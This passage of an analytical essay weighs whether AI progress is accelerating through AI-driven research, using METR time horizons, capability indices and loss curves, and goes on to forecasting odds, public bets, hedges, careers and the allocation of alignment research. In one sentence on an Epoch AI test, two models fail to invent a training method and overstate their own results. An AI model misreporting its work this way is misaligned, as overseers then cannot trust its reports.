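Training compute did not grow any faster, so algorithms, which account for only part of overall progress, must supply the whole increase. Cotra estimates that they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and allows for 2 to 3 given the uncertainties. The growth figures in *From AGI to ASI* give a similar result. Compute grows 3.75-fold a year and algorithms contribute a further factor of 3, so doubling the total growth rate without faster compute growth would require algorithms to improve 3.2 times as fast.

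If experiment compute is unchanged, the equation above makes the algorithmic speed-up equal to L^a, where L is the factor by which labour rises and a is the weight of labour. If a is one half, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4-fold to 9-fold. This estimate is sensitive to the value of a, so the range would be 3-fold to 5-fold if a were two thirds, and 8-fold to 27-fold if it were one third.

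Finally, faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, so the extra labour must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates roughly tenfold for today but calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the tenfold figure assumes that METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, and because people often misjudge their own productivity. Some evidence avoids both problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR dispute this argument, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the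 old. By Cotra's estimate, a labour uplift a little above two would be far too small to double overall progress.

### What the loss curves add

Pretraining loss comes from a different stage of development and does not depend on anyone's choice of benchmark tasks. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines, joined at a trend break in February 2026, to OpenAI's data on 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

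The ratio is so large partly because OpenAI's loss had barely moved before GPT-5.3, when the steep fall begins. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), it then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 4 to 10, depending on how the trend is fitted.

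The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI's set of test code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to carry more text and is harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the chart understates progress from 2023 and 2024. That would exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it could not have caused the recent fall if the later models share a tokenizer.

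A fall in loss is also not enough to identify its cause. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same plot against training compute instead of dates. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Only improvement from better methods would be a sign of faster research.

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

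#### Why loss and capability indices disagree

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, has a break in February 2026, though one might expect one if OpenAI's base models began to improve several times faster then. This does not contradict the assessment of Anthropic, which concerned one company's models and an earlier break, in October 2025.

METR's Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports. Models differ in their base ability to predict text and in how well they use many output tokens, such as by working through a problem at length. Loss measures only the first ability, while the ECI and the MCI reflect both because they let models use tokens freely. According to Techkoll's summary of the argument, OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between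 the two.

Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The index could therefore have risen steadily, first because models learned to use more tokens well and later because the base models improved.

The explanation fits, but METR devised it after seeing the discrepancy. It also awkwardly requires gains from the use of tokens to have slowed at about the same time as loss began falling much faster, since the ECI stayed straight. If those gains pick up again while loss keeps falling, the ECI should bend upwards in 2027.

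### Explanations that need no feedback loop

A speed-up can also come from a company's one-time adoption of a new method. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's report came out. The ECI frontier's rate of improvement had already roughly doubled once, when reasoning models appeared in the second half of 2024.

On nostalgebraist's reading, that earlier break came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's show no sign of it in 2024. Anthropic's break came in late 2025, is visible in the ordinary ECI, and also roughly doubled the slope. If the feedback loop had added to the gain from reasoning, the frontier might now be moving at four times its original speed. Instead, each company has sped up once, at a different time. The simplest explanation would be that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after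 OpenAI.

This explains both the size of the break and why there was none in 2024. Kaplan's data also support the mechanism, because Anthropic's large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability scores a great deal while hardly changing loss. But Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before the break, so the explanation works only if the scale of the training made the difference, not its introduction. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025, but it disagrees with nostalgebraist about what keeps progress fast now. Most of its evidence on that point is secret.

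Reinforcement learning could also produce a temporary speed-up. Developers at first used little computing power on it compared with pretraining, so they could expand it much faster than their total compute. Once it takes up a sizeable share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that the time horizon, then growing about tenfold a year, would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It has not slowed yet. METR's November update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year.

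A one-off event could explain the break in OpenAI's loss curve. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026, close to the break, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. OpenAI could then use the improvements and computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 are long enough for a large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat".

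The weaker break at Anthropic supports gw, since a company that never stopped improving its pretraining would have no backlog to release. If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI's loss should return to roughly its average rate of decline since GPT-4 once the company has caught up. That rate is about 0.04 a year if the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from autumn 2026.

OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. Loss would reach that range in about a year and a half to two years at a rate of 0.04 a year, or in about five or six months at the recent rate of 0.156 a year. Measurements of loss should therefore show which forecast is closer by the middle of 2027.

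| Explanation | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop with a strength above 1 | Capability indices bend upwards again without faster growth in compute |
| Feedback loop with a strength below 1 | The pace rises somewhat further and then settles |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic late | Anthropic's index keeps rising in a straight line at its present slope |
| Reinforcement learning is catching up with pretraining | The time horizon grows more slowly, by 2027 at the latest |
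| OpenAI released a backlog of pretraining work | OpenAI's loss soon falls much more slowly |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. The best case against a feedback loop combines late reinforcement learning at Anthropic with delayed pretraining at OpenAI, because together they would explain the two most striking pieces of public evidence.

The hypothesis that Anthropic's AECI scores are rising in a straight line should be fairly easy to refute if it is false. The trend that METR fitted rises by about 29 points a year. If that slope increased steadily by 50% over the coming year, the score would end the year about 7 points above the trend line. Epoch AI's published 90% intervals for single models are typically 3 to 5 points wide, so a 7-point gap should be visible within a year if the AECI is about as precise. A continued straight line would be harder to interpret, because a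 weak feedback loop that has already settled would also produce one.

### Evidence from work inside the companies

The feedback loop depends on how much AI adds to actual research, which benchmark scores may overstate. The gap Naam found between benchmarks and in-house work is wider when he compares the in-house figures with benchmark results for the best model of the time instead of the same model. On 1 September 2026, the longest 80% time horizon inferred from ECI scores was 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate for in-house work is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9, so the benchmark figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's.

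There is independent evidence of such a gap in ordinary programming. METR's *Notes* summarises its March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass a leading benchmark's automatic tests.

Naam records three replies to his argument, one of which is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. Analysts have to convert its scores into hours, and METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so part of the widening gap could come from the conversion. But OpenAI's in-house figure does not depend on the ECI, so a better index would not change Naam's finding that this figure grew slowly between June and October.

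Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so the slow growth at OpenAI and Google does not refute METR's findings about Anthropic, though it does make those findings harder to extend to the whole industry.

The third reply is that real work includes requests no one could complete as stated, and these lower the 80% horizon sharply. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With METR's success curve and a slope β of 1, that cuts the 80% horizon by three quarters. But a constant share of impossible tasks would lower the horizon by the same factor every month, so it could explain part of the gap but not why the gap has grown.

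Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested a more demanding part of research by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they didn't know about. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models came closer but did not fully match the human method. They already knew about it, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

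Neither the short in-house horizons nor the failures of invention rule out a large speed-up. Researchers can still choose the ideas, hand the coding to AI, check the results every few minutes and run many more experiments. But as AI takes over the coding, the work left for people takes up a growing share of the time, and labour stops rising in step with coding ability. For the loop to stay strong, AI would also have to get better at choosing and inventing ideas.

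### How forecasters revised their views

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of very fast AI progress, changed its forecasts five days after METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a "superhuman AI researcher" as its central milestone. This is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

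They calculate from METR's figures that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

The size of the model's error depends on how literally one takes METR's central estimate. If overall progress has sped up by a factor of only 1.3, the lower figure that METR would not find surprising, then AI's 80% share of the speedup is a factor of about 1.2, which is within the range Greenblatt had expected.

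Lifland and colleagues then forecast the milestone in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only runs with a speed-up that matches METR's | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
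| Exponential extrapolation of the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but most of the methods rely on METR's assessment, Anthropic's internal figures or both. An error in either source would therefore shift several dates at once.

The earliest date is also the least reliable. Keeping only the runs that match a result that was very unlikely under the model leaves its most extreme settings. Those settings may be right, but the model's structure could equally be wrong, and then the remaining runs would be a poor guide to 2027. The predicted date moved later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. They had not settled on an explanation for the miss when they published, and they describe their analysis of it as highly preliminary.

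Davidson (2026), a researcher at the think tank Forethought, draws a more moderate conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but that the evidence is only moderate that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The second claim depends on whether the feedback loop can sustain itself with a fixed amount of computing power, and he considers it in three stages that correspond to s, a and 1/b in the equation above.

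The first stage is how much research labour each gain in capability provides. Anthropic's AECI score rose in one year by about as much as it would ordinarily rise in two. Davidson would have expected that gain to add far less labour than METR's report implies, so he now thinks capability gains add much more research labour than he used to.

He changed his mind only slightly about how much extra labour adds to total research effort. The pace of progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that labour hardly helps without more compute. But it does not test the view he finds more plausible, that compute will cap the pace at several times today's. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, and extra labour could not find those without larger computers.

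Davidson slightly raised the estimate for the last stage, how much capability each unit of effort yields, because part of the speed-up seems to have come from progress being easier than expected. A sceptic who accepts that the pace of progress has doubled but denies that AI supplied the labour must conclude that research effort yields more than people thought, unless hiring or experiment compute also sped up a lot. A higher yield would make the loop stronger once AI does supply the labour. The sceptic could partly avoid this conclusion by pointing to the late arrival of reinforcement learning, since one rich discovery need not mean that the next ones will be as easy.

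Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but that it "could still go either way". If compute becomes a bottleneck, the weight of labour, a, will shrink as labour becomes plentiful. A loop with strength above 1 today could then drop below 1, and progress would accelerate for a time before settling at a much faster pace than today's.

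## What odds should a planner put on each shape, and how can they be staked?

The measurements so far are compatible with exponential growth, faster-than-exponential growth, and a logistic curve with a high ceiling. A planner therefore has to work with odds and base them mostly on information other than the capability curve.

### What the data can do to the odds

Bayes' rule describes how data change the odds between two hypotheses:

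odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if the first hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if the second is true. Suppose a planner gives exponential and logistic growth equal odds, and the data are 1.5 times as probable under exponential growth. The planner multiplies the odds by 1.5, so 50:50 becomes 60:40. A colleague who started at 80:20 ends at 86:14, and another who started at 20:80 ends at 27:73. All three move towards exponential growth, but the two colleagues disagree almost as much as before.

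A ratio this small is easy to get, because a logistic curve makes no definite prediction until someone specifies its ceiling. Its likelihood is an average over possible ceilings, weighted by how plausible each seemed before the data came in. Suppose the planner spreads probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over time-horizon ceilings from one hour to a million hours. If the horizon is now about 40 hours, the data might rule out ceilings below 100 hours, which make up a third of that range, and fit the higher ones about as well as they fit an exponential. The logistic shape then has two thirds of the exponential's likelihood, a ratio of 1.5 in the exponential's favor.

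This planner ends with 40% on logistic growth but only 13% on a ceiling below 2,000 hours, which would keep AI from ever reaching a working year. If the planner had guessed that the highest plausible ceiling was 10,000 hours, the same data would leave 33% on logistic growth and 22% on a ceiling below 2,000 hours.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* says of the four curves it fitted, "Your priors rule here." The 6-point gap between their leave-one-out scores overstates the independent evidence, because errors on related tasks tend to occur together. If the scores could be read as likelihoods, the gap would be a likelihood ratio of about 400.

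Eight independent data sets, each favoring the same shape with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would turn 50:50 odds into 96:4. AI forecasters don't have eight independent sets, because the time horizon, the ECI and the company indices mostly describe the same models, often on similar tasks.

### A default from the age of the trend

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggests a default for people who don't trust any model of AI progress. Under Lindy's law, a process will go on for about as long as it has already gone on. Alexander counts seven years of rapid AI progress, from 2019. The chance that a trend of age t0 ends within the next s years is then

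s/(t0 + s),

which for two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

The formula assumes that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, so that a trend of age t0 has a chance of t0/t of reaching age t. The philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows how this can arise. Suppose a trend has a constant chance k per year of ending, and that every k from zero to some maximum K seems equally plausible at the start. Averaging the survival curve e^(−kt) over all these values gives

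S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt).

Once Kt is large, S(t) is close to 1/(Kt), so dividing S(t) by S(t0) gives about t0/t. The trend's survival is evidence that k is small, but the trend itself does not become sturdier with age.

A seven-year-old trend has an even chance of reaching 14 years, so its median remaining lifetime is seven years. The mean is infinite, because the probability of extremely long lifetimes falls too slowly. Alexander writes that the trend should last another seven years "on average", which is true only of the median. For the mean to be seven years, the exponent would have to be 2, and the trend would have a 40% chance of ending within two years.

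Ord shows that an exponent of 2 also results if a trend's risk of ending rises in proportion to its age and only the scale of the risk is unknown. This assumption may suit AI better, since investment cannot keep multiplying by 2.5 a year for long. If the risk rises exponentially, as it does for people in old age, the Lindy effect disappears.

The starting date matters even more than the exponent. Alexander's rule for a mysterious trend is to count from the last time it changed shape, and AI progress seems to have changed shape since 2019.

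| Start of the present trend | Age (years) | Chance of a change within two years, exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 | 18% | 33% |
| 2019, start of the "scaling era" | 7 | 22% | 40% |
| September 2024, first reasoning model | 2.25 | 47% | 72% |
| October 2025, break in Anthropic's scores | 1.2 | 63% | 86% |

These are the chances of any change, including a speed-up, and the last two starting dates each marked a speed-up. Lindy's law therefore cannot give the odds of a plateau without more information about which way the curve will bend. Alexander recommends the law only to people who treat AI as a black box, and thinks it is better to understand the process.

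### Odds from a model of the inputs

A model of the inputs calculates progress from computing power, data and research labour. It can give early warning of constraints, and a planner can also use it to replace a question about shape with one about something measurable. In the previous section's example, labour and compute matter equally, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes ideas 1.5 times harder to find. Growth then accelerates without extra staff or computers if each doubling also multiplies research labour by more than 1.5², or 2.25. A planner who is 60% confident that labour will increase by that much should put 60% on superexponential growth, provided that compute doesn't become a tighter bottleneck later.

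The drawback is that a single wrong number can make such a model fail. A discussion at Astral Codex Ten drew this lesson from "bio anchors", Cotra's 2020 attempt to date transformative AI from the computing power it would need. Suppose, for illustration, that a milestone requires a million times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows elevenfold a year, including a factor of 3 from better algorithms, AI reaches the milestone in 5.8 years. If algorithms improve by a factor of only 1.3 a year, it takes 8.8 years. A thousandfold error in the compute requirement would also move the date by about three years.

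The structure of the model can also be wrong. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up much of the available compute, but that has not happened so far. The AI Futures Project's model put the probability of a speed-up that METR's figures then implied at less than 4%. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers built a simplified version of that model. Simplifying makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but any wrong assumption that remains can distort the forecast just as much.

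One participant in the Astral Codex Ten discussion preferred extrapolation, which has worked well for computer chips, American GDP and solar power. If progress is equally likely to be slower than the trend, on it or faster, then any milestone on the trend has a two-thirds chance of arriving on time or early. But equal thirds are hard to justify, since someone who splits "slower" into a plateau and a gentler exponential, and gives all four possibilities equal odds, would put that chance at one half.

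### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord has also proposed taking the odds from disagreement among experts. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that most people should spread their probability over decades rather than hold short or long timelines, because informed people disagree too much for anyone to be sure that their own camp is right. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

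Individual forecasters are unsure too. In the forecast that Ord cites, Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord forecasts a different milestone, AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years away to a hundred.

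These odds on dates also imply odds on shapes. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months until 2038, they would double about 40 times, growing a trillionfold. So about half of Ord's probability must be on futures in which growth slows sharply or the time horizon is a poor guide to AI's effect on the world. Under Lindy's law, a seven-year-old trend has a 63% chance of changing within 12 years, which is roughly consistent with this.

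One objection is that forecasts go out of date. Ord's evidence includes surveys from 2022 and 2023, and he notes that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. If revisions keep going in one direction, a mixture that includes old forecasts will give dates that are too late. The AI Futures forecasters, including Kokotajlo, moved their dates forward again in November 2026. In Ord's favour, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later after 2023 while Erdil's moved earlier, as you would expect if each had been too confident.

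Some of the spread among the experts also comes from definitions, because Amodei, Erdil and Kokotajlo each described a different kind of AI. Two of Ord's own examples of transformative effects, half of all people becoming permanently unemployable and technological progress doubling in speed, could happen many years apart.

A third difficulty is that planners cannot decide how to act from a broad distribution alone, because effort may matter more in some futures than in others. But Ord insists that uncertainty does not justify picking a convenient date. He compares an official who does so to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year.

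No formula combines these sources, but a defensible starting point for the next two years is about 50% on growth near the present rate, 30% on a further speed-up and 20% on a marked slowdown. Counting from the first reasoning models, Lindy's law gives about even odds of a change. METR's evidence that AI is accelerating research favours a speed-up over a slowdown. A planner who discounts that evidence because Anthropic redacted so much of it could instead put 20% on a speed-up and 30% on a slowdown without contradicting any measurement.

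### What makes a wager informative about shape

A bet can test such odds only if the curves predict clearly different outcomes. The worked example in the first section used an exponential and a superexponential curve, both starting at 16 hours. In the table below, the threshold of each bet is halfway between those two curves on a logarithmic scale. The table assumes a 95% chance that the measured horizon is within a factor of two of the true one, which is about the accuracy of METR's revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

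| Bet settles after | Threshold (hours) | Chance of passing it if growth is superexponential | Chance if growth is exponential | Likelihood ratio if the horizon passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 68 | 57% | 43% | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 162 | 75% | 25% | 3 |
| 18 months | 836 | 99% | 1% | 110 |

The eight-month bet would barely change anyone's mind, but the 18-month bet would almost settle the question. Even a late bet needs a well-chosen threshold. If the threshold were 100 hours after 18 months, the horizon would pass it on both curves, and the bettors would learn nothing about which curve was right. Real bets are less informative than these because nobody knows either curve's growth rate exactly.

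### Public wagers on AI progress

Some wagers are directly about the time horizon. In March, traders in *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a market on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, put 53% on less than four months and 5% on more than seven. METR's November figure of 3.6 months falls in a bracket they gave 17%, although the market settles at the end of December by its own method. One year's doubling time measures only the slope. A series of such markets would be more useful for judging the shape, since superexponential growth requires the doubling time to keep falling.

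In February, Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* gave a 34% chance to a horizon above 24 hours and 14% to one above 40. Cotra's January forecasts already felt "much too conservative" a month later. By November, the longest reported horizon was about a working week. That does not require superexponential growth, since Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and doubling every 131 days would raise that to 37 hours a year later. The forecasters seem to have underestimated the rate of exponential growth.

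Most bets for real money concern milestones. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the largest one discussed here, in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan bets against Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to multiply economic growth. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus, a prominent sceptic of generative AI, bets against Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. In *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*, Besiroglu (2025) describes a bet with the mathematician Daniel Litt. In the earlier *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet against fast progress, and two people accepted.

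| Side expecting fast progress, and opponents | Fast side wins if | Deadline | Fast side breaks even at | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | US real GDP per person is 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier | End of 2033 | 20% | Open |
| Barnett against Caplan | World output is 30% above its previous yearly peak | Start of 2043 | 20% | Open |
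| Brundage against Marcus | AI can do 8 of 10 listed tasks | End of 2027 | 91% | Open |
| Besiroglu against Litt | AI alone writes papers fit for a leading mathematics journal, for $100,000 of compute each | March 2030 | 25% | Open, but Litt expects to lose |
| Two takers against Barnett and Besiroglu | At least two of seven AI milestones happen | Start of 2026 or of 2030 | 50% or 75% | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |

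The growth bets are unusually easy to judge, because American output per person normally grows by about 2% a year, far below 15%, and Moll's terms exclude a rebound from a recession. But GDP depends on how quickly the economy puts AI to use as well as on what AI can do. Caplan expects shortages, slow distribution and building permits to hold back growth however good the technology is. So the fast side could lose under any of the three shapes of the capability curve.

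Barnett and Besiroglu lost because their thresholds were low. One milestone was a score of 80% in every subject of a multiple-choice test on which random guessing earns 25%. Barnett wrote afterwards that the existing trend pointed to more than 90% within a few years, and that he was surprised so few people had taken the bet. Steady progress was enough for the other side to win, so the result is weak evidence about whether progress accelerated.

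Their odds were also awkward. They wanted to challenge a claim that there was more than a 30% chance that dangerous AI was three to seven years away, but anyone who took the 2030 version of the bet needed to be 75% confident of winning. Commenters objected that a person could believe the claim and still refuse the bet. Barnett replied that the milestones fell far short of dangerous AI, so anyone who believed the claim should have thought the milestones much more likely. A bet on the disputed claim itself would have avoided this argument.

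The Marcus–Brundage bet combines very different abilities. Four of the ten tasks are at the limit of what people can do, such as making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and the fast side needs at least two of those four to win. Because a panel of judges decides, a narrow result would be hard to translate into a growth rate. Litt will judge his own bet, but he has been candid about how it is going. He offered 3:1 odds in March 2025, and Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him, less than a year later, as expecting to lose.

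*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet that would detect a collapse in AI revenue but could miss a plateau. It covers the years to 2026, and its conditions include annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic and quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at the chip maker Nvidia. Both companies could stop growing without revenue falling that low. One party gave the bet's conditions about a 25% chance and the other about 4%.

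### When winnings are worth less to the winner

Betting odds can differ from what people believe because money may be more useful in some futures than in others. For this reason, Caplan and Barnett set their stakes as amounts of the S&P 500 share index. Caplan explains that if Barnett is right, $2,000 will be a trivial sum in 2043.

Let w be the value of a dollar to the winner in a fast-growth future, relative to its value in a slow one. At 4:1 odds, someone betting on fast growth breaks even at a probability of

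1/(1 + 4w).

If w is 1, the break-even probability is 20%. It rises to 33% if everyone is so rich that a dollar matters half as much, and to 71% if a dollar matters a tenth as much. A person could therefore think explosive growth more likely than not and still sensibly turn down the bet. Indexing the stakes to consumer prices, as Moll and MacAskill did, protects the winner against inflation but not against a dollar mattering less when everyone is richer.

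Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to collect. Bettors get around this by paying the pessimist in advance. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, describes giving €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation.

For Colbourn, the bet amounts to a loan at about 21% a year above inflation. Critics pointed out that an ordinary loan would be cheaper. That holds however likely extinction is, because neither the bet nor the loan needs repaying if everyone is dead. Colbourn replied that he had no stable income and could not get a bank loan, and that he mainly wanted to show how seriously he took the risk. Because he made the bet partly for publicity, its terms are a poor measure of anyone's probabilities.

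Paying in advance also creates a risk of default. A pessimist gains only by spending the money before the deadline, and then has less left for the repayment. Grilo calculated that the bet was worthwhile if at least 60% of the repayment arrived, and trusted Colbourn to repay.

### What market hedges can and cannot do

People who never make a public bet can still take a position by buying shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models an investor who fears that AI will destroy the value of their work. AI agents wrote all of the paper except the preface, where Chen warns of some mathematical errors, so it is best read as an illustration of how such a hedge works.

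In the model's main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, and their dividends become 3.2 times as large. Because the household is poorer, an extra dollar is worth 3.2 times as much to it as before, given the risk aversion Chen assumes. This is the reverse of Caplan's problem, in which winnings lose value because AI has made the winner rich. The same bet can therefore act as insurance for someone AI would make poorer.

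The hedge has several limits. Other investors want it too, which raises its price. In Chen's model, a 1% chance of such a leap in each period roughly doubles the price of AI shares relative to their dividends. Much of the gain goes to founders, private investors and companies that do not exist yet, so the public cannot capture it by buying shares. Shares also pay nothing after extinction. Their value depends on profits, which competition could erode even if capabilities rise quickly.

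Some bets could pay out before the AI arrives. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, have less reason to save, which should push up real interest rates. An investor who bets on rising rates would profit once other investors came to expect the same, while money was still useful. But interest rates also move for many reasons unrelated to AI, so a planner couldn't use them or share prices to tell which shape AI progress is following.

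### Careers as bets that are hard to reverse

Most people who work on AI safety have far more at stake in their careers than in any wager. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate is betting that its results will still matter in five years. Ord applies similar reasoning to books, which he thinks take about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so a book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. Before that discount, a book only has to be 1.25 times as valuable as a project that has an immediate impact to be equally worthwhile.

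That figure depends heavily on the forecast. The AI Futures forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. If such AI would make the book useless, the book keeps at most 35% to 65% of its value and must be about 1.5 to 2.9 times as good as the quick project to be worth choosing. The book could still be the better choice, since Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it stays the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

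Forethought's list of such long-term work includes founding organisations and research fields, doing foundational research, training students and advancing in government. Ord gives encouraging examples. Giving What We Can, the charity pledge organisation he helped to start in 2009, now has more than 10,000 members, and AI governance has grown from one researcher's idea into a field with hundreds of practitioners. But these projects had ten years or more to grow, so they show how much long-term work can achieve with enough time, not how likely we are to have that time now. Ord also advises against tailoring long-term work to today's governments and leading companies, since both may be different by the time the work produces results.

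A career is harder to reverse than a cash bet, so a person may want to wait for better evidence before choosing one. Whether waiting helps depends on how much the evidence will reveal. Suppose a long project is worth 3 if progress is slow and nothing if it is fast, a short project is worth 1 either way, and the odds are 50:50. Starting the long project now is worth 1.5 on average. Waiting a year reduces the long project's value to 2.4 if progress is slow. If the year's data settled the question, the person could always choose the better project, and waiting would be worth 1.7 on average. If the data only moved the odds to 57:43 one way or the other, like the eight-month bet above, the long project would still be the better choice in both cases, and waiting would only lower its average value from 1.5 to 1.2.

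Savings can offset part of the risk. A researcher whose skills will be useful only if AI progresses slowly could hold some AI shares, which would probably gain value if it progresses fast. Being paid partly in an AI company's shares adds to the risk, since an employee could lose both their job and their savings if the industry slumps.

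## How should alignment research be divided across the possible shapes?

A researcher can usually follow only one career, but a funder or a large laboratory can assign people to prepare for several possible futures. The best division of alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, depends on how likely each future is and how much difference more work would make in it.

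### The allocation rule

Suppose that work aimed at one scenario helps only if that scenario comes true. Let p be the scenario's probability, x the share of all effort that goes to it, and L its leverage, meaning how much a unit of effort improves the outcome if the scenario is the true one. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, and the planner should choose the shares that maximise

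Σ pL × log x.

An extra unit of effort in a scenario is then worth pL/x. If that figure were higher in one scenario than in another, moving effort there would help, so at the best division it is the same everywhere. Each share is therefore proportional to probability times leverage:

x = pL/Σ(pL).

The odds suggested in the previous section covered two years. Research agendas run longer, which leaves more time for growth to slow. The odds in this example are therefore 30% for superexponential growth, 40% for exponential growth and 30% for growth that levels off.

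| Leverage under the three shapes | Superexponential | Exponential | Levelling off |
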